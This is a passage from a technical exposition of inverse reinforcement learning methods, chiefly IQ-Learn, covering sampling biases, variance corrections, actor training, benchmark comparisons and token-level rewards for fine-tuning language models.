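1. By the same swap of max and min as before, π_(k+1) minimises the divergence from ρ_π(s,a) to ρ_E(s)·π_k(a|s), minus entropy. Its score on this objective is therefore no higher than that of π_k.
2. For π_k itself, the action probabilities in the ratio cancel, so its score is exactly F(π_k).
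3. For π_(k+1) they don't cancel. But f is convex, so averaging f over actions gives at least f of the average ratio (Jensen's inequality), and that average is ρ_π(s)/ρ_E(s). The score of π_(k+1) is therefore at least F(π_(k+1)).

Together these give F(π_(k+1)) ≤ F(π_k).

At least for a table of Q-values and a smooth f, the algorithm can't stop early at a poor policy, although the theorem alone doesn't show this. The objective in step 1 is never below F and equals it at π_k, so the two have the same slope there. If π_k minimises that objective, it is therefore a stationary point of F, and a global minimum because F is convex in the occupancy measure. The practical algorithm updates π_k after every gradient step instead of after a full maximisation, so neither the theorem nor this argument covers it directly.

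A learner can match the expert's time in each state and still have a different policy. In the two-state example, the expert starts in x, chooses L 73% of the time in x and 12% of the time in y, and spends 81% of its discounted time in x. A learner that chooses L 61% of the time in both states spends the same share of its discounted time in each state as the expert does. It has the most random policy that matches those shares, and the method approaches this policy as α grows. As an earlier section showed, no state-only reward can reproduce the expert's policy here, because such a reward gives the same preference between L and R in both states.

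On a maze task with a point-shaped agent, Garg and colleagues recovered state-only rewards that were high on all sides of the target, as they should be if the direction of movement doesn't matter. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that the state-only form of IQ-Learn performs poorly on standard robot benchmarks. They train a network on the learner's data to predict which action leads from one state to the next, then use its guesses at the expert's actions in place of the learner's actions.

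## What changes when the expectations are estimated from data?

The objective J*(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γ·E[V*(s')])] − (1−γ)·E[V*(s0)] contains expectations over expert data, next states and starting states. A learning algorithm only has access to recorded transitions (s, a, s'), so it replaces each expectation with a sample average. For expert data and starting states, this causes no bias if the samples come from the right distributions. The expectation over next states is harder to replace because it is inside φ. With continuous actions, the algorithm also has to estimate V*.

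### The starting states

The direct way to estimate (1−γ)·E[V*(s0)] is to average V* over the first states of the demonstrations. This estimate is unbiased, but each demonstration supplies only one starting state. Garg and colleagues found that the Q-network overfits to these few states. It can raise the objective by lowering V* in those states, without learning anything about other states.

They therefore apply the telescoping identity in reverse and estimate the term as the average of V*(s) − γ·V*(s') over many transitions. This is exact if the transitions follow the discounted occupancy measure of any policy that starts from p0.

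When the learner can interact with the environment, these transitions come partly from a replay buffer, a store of its own past experience. It doesn't matter that the buffer mixes many old policies, because a mixture of occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. But a buffer normally samples every step of an episode equally often, whereas an occupancy measure weights step t by γ^t. Over an episode of T steps, the equally weighted average is

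(1−γ)·(average of V* over the T states) + γ·[V*(s_0) − V*(s_T)]/T

In a long episode the second part is small, so the estimate reflects the value of a typical visited state instead of a starting state. In the two-state example, the exact term for an expert who starts in x is 0.5 × 1.313 = 0.657. In the long run that expert spends 69% of the time in y, where the soft value is higher, so equal weighting gives 0.939.

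This error mainly affects the level of Q in each state. Adding c(s) to Q changes the expert's average reward and the starting-state term by equal amounts only if both averages correspond to the same starting distribution. Otherwise, only the reward penalty stops some choice of c from raising the objective indefinitely. The mismatch shrinks as the learner's behaviour approaches the expert's. Garg and colleagues got their best results by drawing half of the transitions from the buffer and half from the expert, which also halves the mismatch.

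### Behavioural cloning with a penalty

Without access to the environment, Garg and colleagues use only expert transitions for the starting-state term. The next state's value then cancels:

E_expert[Q(s,a) − γ·V*(s')] − E_expert[V*(s) − γ·V*(s')] = E_expert[Q(s,a) − V*(s)]

Writing r for the implied reward T*Q, the whole objective becomes

E_expert[log π_Q(a|s)] − E_expert[r − φ(r)]

The first term is the objective of behavioural cloning, which trains the policy as a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state. An earlier section derived the same term from exact expectations. Here the cancellation occurs within each transition, so it holds under any weighting of the data. Sampling all steps equally only changes which states count most in training.

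For the squared penalty, the second term is

(1/4α)·E_expert[(Q(s,a) − γ·E[V*(s')])²]

This is a squared temporal-difference error with the reward set to zero. The temporal-difference error is the difference between a Q-value and the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Garg and colleagues point out that the objective matches that of conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed dataset, when all rewards in the dataset are zero.

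Cloning alone leaves the level of Q undetermined in every state. The penalty ties these levels together along the expert's path, but it doesn't stop the Q-values of actions the expert never takes from falling without limit.

Garg and colleagues tested the link between successive states on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with a single demonstration. Setting γ = 0 removes the link but keeps a penalty on Q(s,a)². Training was stable at γ = 0.99, but the agent's returns decayed strongly at γ = 0. This suggests that the link helps, although the comparison covers only one task.

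### One sampled next state

The exact penalty depends on the average of V* over all possible next states, but a recorded transition contains only one. Suppose γ = 0.99, Q(s,a) = 99, and action a in state s leads with equal probability to a state worth 90 or 110. The implied reward is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. The table shows the result when the algorithm applies φ to each sample separately, for the squared penalty with α = 1 and for the corrected form of reverse KL, φ(r) = 1 − exp(−r).

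| | Reward | φ, squared penalty | φ, corrected KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state worth 90 | 9.9 | −14.6 | 1.0 |
| Next state worth 110 | −9.9 | −34.4 | −19,929 |
| Average over samples | 0 | −24.5 | −9,964 |
| φ of the exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sampled rewards have the correct average, but the sampled values of φ don't. Because φ is concave, Jensen's inequality makes the sampled objective too low. For the squared penalty, the size of the error follows from

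E[(Q(s,a) − γ·V*(s'))²] = (Q(s,a) − γ·E[V*(s')])² + γ²·Var(V*(s'))

Dividing by 4α gives an extra penalty of γ²·Var(V*(s'))/(4α), which is 24.5 in the example. Kang stresses that the variance term depends on Q and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

The extra penalty doesn't contain Q(s,a), so the algorithm can reduce it only by making the possible next states more equal in value. The reward log π has a soft value of zero everywhere, so it incurs no extra penalty. The bias therefore favours reward functions that explain the expert's actions by their immediate reward rather than their consequences.

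Suppose each action in the two-state example leads to the wrong state a fifth of the time, and the expert starts in x. With a very light squared penalty and exact expectations, the recovered soft values are 1.07 in x and 0.59 in y. If a single sampled next state replaces each expectation, they are 1.07 and 0.70, however much data there is. The policy is the same in both cases, but the rewards differ.

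The corrected KL form removes the logarithm that biased ValueDICE's gradients, but this second bias remains because E[V*(s')] is still inside an exponential. The corrected form's gradients are unbiased only if s and a determine the next state, although Garg and colleagues describe them as unbiased. The bias also disappears when φ is linear, as it is for the integral probability metrics.

When transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and one next state is enough. This is true of language-model training and of the physics simulator used for IQ-Learn's robot tasks. Good results on those robot tasks are therefore no evidence that the bias is harmless when transitions are stochastic.

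Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would also solve the problem, because the product of the sampled rewards has the right average. In the example, the product is 98 half of the time and −98 the other half, so it averages to 0. Recorded data rarely contain such pairs, a difficulty known as the double-sampling problem.

### Estimating the variance and subtracting it

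Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove the bias with a second function, ζ(s,a), trained to predict V*(s'). The best prediction under squared error is the mean, and the error that remains is the variance:

Var(V*(s')) = min over ζ: E[(V*(s') − ζ)²]

Their algorithm is GLADIUS, the anchored estimator from an earlier section. It subtracts this estimate from the sampled squared error for the anchor action a_s, whose known reward is g(s):

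min over Q, max over ζ: E_expert[−log π_Q(a|s) + 1(a = a_s)·{(g(s) + γ·V*(s') − Q(s,a))² − γ²·(V*(s') − ζ(s,a))²}]

When we expand the two squares, the V*(s')² terms cancel and leave an expression linear in V*(s'), so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed ζ. In the example above, the best ζ is 100. If the known reward is zero, the first square averages 98.01, and so does the second after multiplying by γ², so their difference averages to the correct error of zero.

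The algorithm alternates between a regression step for ζ and a gradient step for Q. At the best ζ, a small change in ζ has no first-order effect on the objective, so the gradient step can treat ζ as fixed. Kang and colleagues fit ζ to all recorded actions, not only the anchors, because they then compute the rewards as Q(s,a) − γ·ζ(s,a). If transitions are deterministic, the correction is zero and the algorithm needs only the gradient step for Q.

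The correction works only if ζ averages over several next states. If the data contain n visits to the same state-action pair, a fully flexible ζ fits the average of the n observed values, which leaves a bias of γ²·Var(V*(s'))/n. With continuous states, nearly every pair appears only once, so a flexible ζ can fit each V*(s') exactly, which makes the correction zero.

This conflicts with an assumption behind the method's convergence guarantee. Kang and colleagues prove that the optimisation error shrinks like 1/T^(1/4) over T steps and the statistical error like 1/√N with N samples. They assume that the class of Q-functions contains the true one, and that training can adjust each network's outputs independently at all the data points. For a linear model, the second assumption requires at least as many features as data points. A ζ this flexible can memorise the sampled next values, so continuous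 problems need something else, such as early stopping, to make it average over similar pairs.

Even an unbiased Bellman error is a weak check on the level of Q. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant C to the true value function produces a Bellman error of only (1−γ)·C. An earlier section showed that such a shift does little harm.

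A similar approach can repair IQ-Learn's own objective. For an f-divergence, φ(r) is the minimum over t of f(t) + t·r, so

E_expert[φ(r)] = min over t(s,a): E_expert[f(t(s,a)) + t(s,a)·(Q(s,a) − γ·V*(s'))]

V*(s') again appears linearly. At the solution, the best t is the ratio ρ_π/ρ_E, and like ζ, it has to average over similar pairs. Maximising over Q now requires an inner minimisation, but this inner problem is convex and separate for each state-action pair, so it is much easier than the reinforcement learning problem that the change of variables removed.

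### Classification followed by regression

The method of van der Laan and colleagues, which shapes log π until the average reward in each state is zero under a reference policy μ, needs no second player. Once a classifier has estimated log π, the method finds the shift c(s) by repeating two steps, starting from v = 0:

1. Compute c(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s)·[γ·v(s,a) − log π(a|s)].
2. Fit a new v(s,a) by regressing c(s') on s and a.

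After the last round, the algorithm computes c once more and returns the reward log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ·v(s,a). In the original two-state example with a uniform μ, c starts at 0.81 in state x and 1.13 in state y. The first round raises them to 1.30 and 1.61, and the second to 1.54 and 1.85. They converge to 1.78 and 2.10.

Each regression minimises a squared error with a single sampled next state, but it has no double-sampling bias because the target c(s') stays fixed during the fit. The target's variance therefore adds a term to the loss that doesn't depend on the function being fitted. In the biased objective, changing Q could also change the variance.

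The number of regressions scales with 1/(1−γ) and with the logarithm of the sample size. With 10,000 samples and γ = 0.99, reducing the initial error by a factor of √10,000 = 100 takes about 460 rounds of regression. The version with a proof uses half of the data for the classifier and a fresh share of the rest for each regression, which would leave about 11 samples per round. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest a variant that uses less computation by taking only one or a few gradient steps per round.

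The error bound of van der Laan and colleagues multiplies the errors of the classifier and the regressions by 1/(1−γ). It also assumes that the data cover the states and actions that μ would visit, and that the regression class contains the exact target of every round. This second condition, Bellman completeness, is stronger than requiring the class to contain the final answer, and enlarging the class can violate it. They tested the method on gridworlds but gave every algorithm the true transition probabilities, so the experiments don't show how well the regressions work with sampled next states.

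### Continuous actions bring back a second network

With continuous actions, IQ-Learn replaces the exact softmax with a separate policy network π, the actor. An algorithm can estimate V^π(s) by sampling an action from π and computing Q(s,a) − log π(a|s). Inside φ, the randomness of that action adds another variance penalty. This penalty shrinks as the actor approaches the softmax, because Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) is the same for every action when π is exactly the softmax.

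Training alternates between changing Q to increase J(π, Q) for the current actor and changing π to increase the average of V^π(s) over stored states. The second update is the soft actor-critic step.

An adversarial actor, like the one in ValueDICE, would instead change π to decrease J. Since J depends on π only through V^π, we can compare the two actors state by state. The slope of J in V^π(s) is minus the quantity

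(1−γ)·p0(s) + γ·Σ P(s|s',a')·ρ_E(s',a')·φ'(r(s',a')), with the sum over all s' and a'

An adversarial actor therefore also raises V^π(s) at each state, weighted by this quantity. The weight is zero in states that are neither starting states nor reachable by the expert's transitions, so the actor learns nothing there. The weight can be negative where the expert's implied rewards are beyond the peak of φ, which is why an adversarial actor moved away from the softmax in an earlier example.

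IQ-Learn's actor weights each state by how often it appears in the stored data, so its weights are never negative. The size of the weights doesn't affect the final policy if the network can represent the softmax of Q exactly. Some networks can't, such as one that always outputs a single bell curve when the softmax has two peaks. The weights then determine how the policy trades off errors between states, and the policy generally doesn't minimize J for that Q.

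Garg and colleagues' convergence argument requires these steps to always move the policy towards the softmax. It assumes that the actor can represent the softmax and that the updates to Q approach the best Q for the current policy. Even when both assumptions hold, alternating between policy and Q updates can fail.

In the earlier one-state problem, the expert takes the first of two actions with probability 0.8, and the squared penalty has α = 1. At the solution, the learner takes that action with probability 0.723. One way to train is to alternate between finding the best Q for the current policy and setting the policy to the softmax of that Q, completing each step before starting the next. Starting from 0.5, the learner's probability of taking the first action then goes to 0.977, 0.099, 0.9998 and 0.076, and keeps jumping between about 0.076 and 0.9999.

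Taking small steps in either the policy or Q stops the cycling in this example. If the policy moves only a tenth of the way to the softmax in each round, it settles at 0.723. Small steps in Q also work if the policy stays at the softmax, because the slope of J in Q is then the slope of J*. Garg and colleagues found that training remained stable in complex environments with an actor learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the rate for Q.

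Chen and colleagues avoid this alternation by finishing Q first and then fitting its soft value with a regression. For a fixed Q, they choose v(s) to minimise the average of

exp(Q(s,a) − v(s)) − (Q(s,a) − v(s)) − 1

over actions drawn from a fixed reference policy. Setting the slope to zero requires the average of exp(Q(s,a) − v(s)) to be 1, which makes v(s) the log of the average of exp Q(s,a). For two actions worth 2 and 1 and a uniform reference policy, v is 1.62, the usual soft value of 2.31 minus log 2. No logarithm is applied to a sample average, so the gradients are unbiased.

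The regression can still need many samples, because a few good actions may dominate the average. If one action in a thousand has a Q-value of 10 and the others have 0, the correct v is 3.14. A sample of 100 actions misses the good action 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.

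## How well does learning a single Q-function work?

Researchers usually test IQ-Learn and related methods in simulations where they know the true reward. They train an expert on that reward, record its behaviour, train the learner on the recording without the reward, and compare the learner's score with the expert's.

### Results from 2021

Garg and colleagues ran IQ-Learn on five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each learner received a single demonstration and could practise in the simulator.

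| Robot | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,274 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn came within 8% of the expert's score on every robot. With ten demonstrations, ValueDICE scored close to IQ-Learn on Ant (4,507 against 4,683) but far below it on Humanoid (2,001 against 5,288). GAIL scored 372 on Humanoid, below behavioural cloning's 2,057. Ho and Ermon had matched the expert on a humanoid with GAIL, though they used larger datasets. Garg and colleagues used a standard library version of GAIL, so its settings may account for part of the gap.

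IQ-Learn plays Atari games from screen images. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19 in Pong, compared with the expert's 21, and 320 in Breakout, compared with 376. Its weakest result in the six games was in BeamRider (3,025 to the expert's 4,295), and in Qbert it outscored the expert by 12,940 to 11,496. Training took about 300,000 steps, whereas Q-learning on the true reward takes over a million. GAIL and ValueDICE still played almost at random after a million steps. SQIL, which uses fixed rewards, did better. On a scale from random to expert play, IQ-Learn's scores were three to seven times as high as those of earlier methods such as SQIL.

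IQ-Learn also did well without any practice. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, it reached expert-level performance from one demonstration, of which Garg and colleagues kept only every 20th step. Removing the expert's actions made the problem harder. IQ-Learn, learning from states alone but with practice, scored 2,507 on Hopper with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten.

A 100-step toy problem illustrates why practice helps. One action in the starting state leads to a good state half the time and to a detour the other half. The correct action in the detour leads back to the good state, but the only demonstration never enters the detour. Behavioural cloning therefore has no example to copy there, and it averages 54 points. IQ-Learn can learn that the correct action returns it to a state the expert visited, and scores 100. SQIL also scores 100, so this advantage over cloning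 doesn't depend on the inverse operator.

### What a reward correlation measures

Garg and colleagues also measured the Pearson correlation between the recovered rewards and the true ones. This correlation is 1 when one quantity is an increasing linear function of the other. It was 0.99 on Hopper and CartPole, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, GAIL's rewards had a correlation of 0.90 and SQIL's 0.72.

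The Hopper figure compares the total rewards of whole episodes, not the rewards of single steps. The CartPole figure must do the same, because the true reward there is 1 at every step and correlation with a constant is undefined. An episode's true total in CartPole is its length, so the total of any recovered reward that is positive and fairly steady will correlate strongly with it. Hopper's true reward includes a fixed bonus for every step before the robot falls, so its total also depends on episode length.

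Comparing totals also hides the ambiguity from potential shaping. In the two-state example, one reward has the smallest average square among those that reproduce the expert who starts in x. It has exactly the same best policy as the original reward, but the correlation between the two across the four state-action pairs is only 0.58. Over endless episodes that start in x, their discounted totals differ by a constant, so the totals have a correlation of 1. A high correlation between totals is evidence that a reward ranks whole episodes correctly. The correlation between single steps may be low simply because the method recovered a different reward from the same equivalent set.

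### Later comparisons

In 2026, Chen and colleagues measured correlations on single state-action samples. They compared their loop-free method, which starts from a diffusion policy, with eight other methods on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a block-pushing task (Push-T) and a robot hand that turns a pen. The hours for the loop-free method include the time spent training the diffusion policy.

| Task | IQ-Learn, hours | Fastest baseline, hours | Loop-free, hours | IQ-Learn, correlation | Loop-free, correlation |
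|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 6.88 | 1.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Medium maze | 10.10 | 2.65 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Large maze | 10.88 | 3.05 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Kitchen | 13.72 | 3.33 | 1.87 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Push-T | 8.55 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Pen | 14.88 | 3.79 | 1.71 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

IQ-Learn had the second-lowest average correlation of the nine methods (0.53), and the loop-free method had the highest (0.77). Shaping may explain some of this difference, since the loop-free method has a separate step for choosing the level of Q. Chen and colleagues ran a fairer test in the mazes and the kitchen by training a new policy on each recovered reward. The loop-free method had the best or nearly the best final score in most of these settings, though its results got worse with only a half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

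The loop-free method was also 6 to 16 times faster than IQ-Learn. More surprisingly, IQ-Learn was slower on every task than DRAIL and DIFO, two adversarial methods that use diffusion models, so removing the adversary evidently doesn't guarantee fast training. But every method processed the same number of steps, which means the training times show how long each step takes and not how many steps a method needs. Needing fewer steps was IQ-Learn's main advantage in 2021. The loop-free method's times also exclude optimising a policy for the reward it learns.

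Moulin and colleagues compared SPOIL with IQ-Learn on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, using demonstrations from IQ-Learn's code and no interaction with the environment during training. Over ten random seeds, the two methods performed comparably and both beat behavioural cloning. SPOIL has no reward penalty and trains a separate policy, so eliminating the policy, as IQ-Learn does, brought no visible benefit on these tasks. But the comparison used the best policy each method found, which can hide instability during training.

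Their other experiment tested whether a complicated expert makes the learner perform worse. The environment had 500 states and 1,000 actions, but seven features were enough to describe every value function. One expert was a softmax of a linear function of those features, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to behave like the first. Behavioural cloning did much worse with the network expert, even though its class of policies contained that expert. SPOIL did well with both. Moulin and colleagues point out that cloning should do better than SPOIL when the expert is simple and the environment is complicated.

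### How much of the gain comes from the inversion?

The clearest evidence for the change of variables comes from a small grid world, where no neural network is needed. In 2021, Garg and colleagues used one to compare a tabular version of IQ-Learn with the classical maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. The two methods recovered very similar rewards, but IQ-Learn was more than three times faster because it didn't have to recompute soft values for each candidate reward.

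The inversion can't fully explain IQ-Learn's results on the robots, because ValueDICE uses it too (without the entropy term) and scored only 645 on Humanoid. The two methods also differ in their divergence, policy updates and reward penalty. Al-Hafez and colleagues note that the extra penalty on the learner's data significantly improves IQ-Learn's performance on continuous control. The expert demonstrations also suited IQ-Learn, because Garg and colleagues recorded them from soft actor-critic agents, which learn approximately softmax policies, in a simulator with deterministic physics.

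Al-Hafez and colleagues reran IQ-Learn, GAIL and SQIL in a single software framework, after checking that their versions performed like the originals. IQ-Learn's published code has two variants for different tasks. One uses the telescoping identity to estimate the learner's expected return, and the other estimates it directly. When the team ran both variants on every task, the direct one did poorly on Hopper, Walker and the larger humanoid Atlas. A fall ends the episode in these tasks, whereas episodes on Ant and Half-Cheetah almost always run to a fixed length.

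They suspect that the cause is that IQ-Learn gives terminal states a value of zero. Suppose the learner gets a reward of −1 at every step and γ = 0.99. Continuing forever is then worth −100, but falling is worth only −1 because the terminal state after it is worth zero, so the learner has a reason to fall. LS-IQ instead values the state after a fall as if the same reward continued forever, which gives −100. In a toy navigation task with an area that ends the episode, the agent reached its goal reliably with this change but not with IQ-Learn's version.

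LS-IQ also replaces the moving target for the expert's Q-values with a constant, the value of earning the highest reward forever. This change, too, raised scores significantly in the ablations. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify it only by intuition, and with it the method is no longer strictly equivalent to the original problem. With these changes, LS-IQ matched or beat every method they compared it with. Much of the performance on robot tasks therefore depends on details that the theory of J* doesn't determine.

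### Fine-tuning a language model

Li and colleagues point out that, for a language model with no discounting and no reward penalty, J* is the log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning maximises. In that case, IQ-Learn is the same as fine-tuning and can't produce a better policy.

A penalty on squared rewards would make the two objectives differ, but not always the resulting policies. The reward of a token is

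r_t = log π_Q(a_t|s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_(t+1))

Suppose each prompt has one demonstrated answer. If V(s_t) equals minus the log-probability of all the remaining tokens, every r_t on that answer is zero. A flexible enough network can reach this solution without changing any token's probability. The penalty therefore affects the policy only if prompts have several answers or the network can't set V freely.

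The fine-tuning objective doesn't determine V, so V's values depend on the pretrained network and on how training happens to change them. This makes the reward Q(s,a) − V(s') partly arbitrary. Li and colleagues remove V by potential shaping and use log π(a|s) as the token's reward.

### Does a good policy imply a good reward?

Li and colleagues support the use of recovered rewards with an error bound. For a policy π, let r̂(π) be the reward that maximises the objective against it, and let r* be the reward at the saddle point. If the penalty ψ is strongly convex with constant μ, their theorem gives

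‖r̂(π) − r*‖ ≤ (1/μ)·‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖

where the norm on the right is the dual of the one on the left. A policy close to the expert would then guarantee a reward close to r*.

The proof starts from the conditions for the best rewards. The best reward against a policy π, r̂(π), satisfies ∇ψ(r̂(π)) = ρ_E − ρ_π, where ∇ψ is the slope of the penalty. At the saddle point, with policy π* and reward r*, this becomes ∇ψ(r*) = ρ_E − ρ_π*. Li and colleagues then assume that ρ_π* equals ρ_E, which makes ∇ψ(r*) zero, so r* minimises the penalty. For a squared penalty, that reward is zero everywhere, whatever the expert does.

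With the learner's own occupancy at the saddle point, subtracting the two conditions gives

∇ψ(r̂(π)) − ∇ψ(r*) = ρ_π* − ρ_π

and the rest of their proof then yields

‖r̂(π) − r*‖ ≤ (1/μ)·‖ρ_π − ρ_π*‖

The reward is therefore close to r* when the policy is close to the regularized solution, which generally differs from the expert. In the earlier one-state problem, the expert takes the first action 80% of the time. The solution with α = 1 takes it 72.3% of the time, and the rewards for the two actions are 0.19 and −0.77. If a policy copies the expert exactly, the right side of the original bound is zero. But the best reward against that policy is zero for both actions, so the second action's reward is off by 0.77.

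Even the corrected bound doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning. The bound requires a strongly convex penalty, but the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without a penalty. In that case, μ is zero and the reward can vary by potential shaping.

The second guarantee covers training on an imperfect reward. If training raises the total recovered reward by m, the total true reward rises by at least m − 2H·δ, where H is the maximum number of tokens and δ is the largest error in any token's reward. With a maximum of 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the total recovered reward must rise by more than 10 before the bound guarantees any improvement.

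### Training on token rewards

Reinforcement learning with log π as the reward and an entropy weight of 1 would return the fine-tuned model itself. Li and colleagues leave out the entropy bonus, so the best policy would always produce the most probable text for each prompt. This favours short answers, because each additional token adds a log-probability of at most zero. An empty answer with probability 0.2 has a total reward of −1.6, while a 50-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total of −5.3.

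To counter this, they subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s,a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

A token now gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. Training on this reward pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it.

In one illustration, Li and colleagues took a correct calculation of overtime pay and changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed.

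For the main experiments, they fine-tuned four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations. They then trained each model further on the same prompts with REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each token in proportion to the rewards that follow it. GPT-4o compared each final model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. The table gives the win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

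| Version | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.6 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| Whole reward at the end of the text | 57.9 | 55.9 | 46.6 | 65.6 |
| Reward that includes V | 58.8 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 63.5 |
| log π alone | 49.8 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 50.6 |

Across four models and four benchmarks, the full method scored best in 15 of 16 comparisons, which included two other methods that learn only from demonstrations. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it beat fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

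The second row uses the same total reward as the first but gives all of it at the end. In plain REINFORCE, both versions have the same average gradient, because rewards from before a token was chosen add only noise to its update. Token-level rewards therefore make learning less noisy without changing the objective. The benefit was 1 to 3 points for three models and 14 for Mistral.

The last row is the most informative about the recovered reward. Using log π alone gave no meaningful improvement for any model, so the gains depend on subtracting the halfway copy, a step that doesn't come from inverse reinforcement learning.

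The row with V is harder to interpret. According to its formula, this version uses the inverse operator's full reward, log π + V(s_t) − V(s_(t+1)), and doesn't subtract the halfway copy. If V is zero at the end of the text, the average gradient should then be the same as with log π alone. Yet the win rates are 8 to 13 points higher. Either this version did subtract the halfway copy, or V was not zero at the end, or the difference in noise had a large effect.

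Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, apply the inverse operator to a pretrained model's logits to improve its reasoning. They object that the resulting reward reflects how likely a step is, which may have little to do with whether it is correct. Their remedy starts by sampling several solutions and keeping those that pass a check on the final result. From these they build a consensus policy and define a potential

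Φ(s) = V(s) − β·KL(s)

where KL(s) is the divergence from the current policy to the consensus policy. Adding γ·Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the inverse operator's reward cancels both soft values. At an entropy weight of 1, this leaves

log π_base(a|s) + β·[KL(s) − γ·KL(s')]

The second term is potential shaping, so if the potential stayed fixed, the term could speed up learning but wouldn't change which policy is best. The reported reasoning accuracy is 8.5% to 14.2% higher than with standard rewards of this kind. The filtered solutions may contribute more to this gain than the new reward does, because another part of the training loss pulls the model's logits directly towards the consensus.
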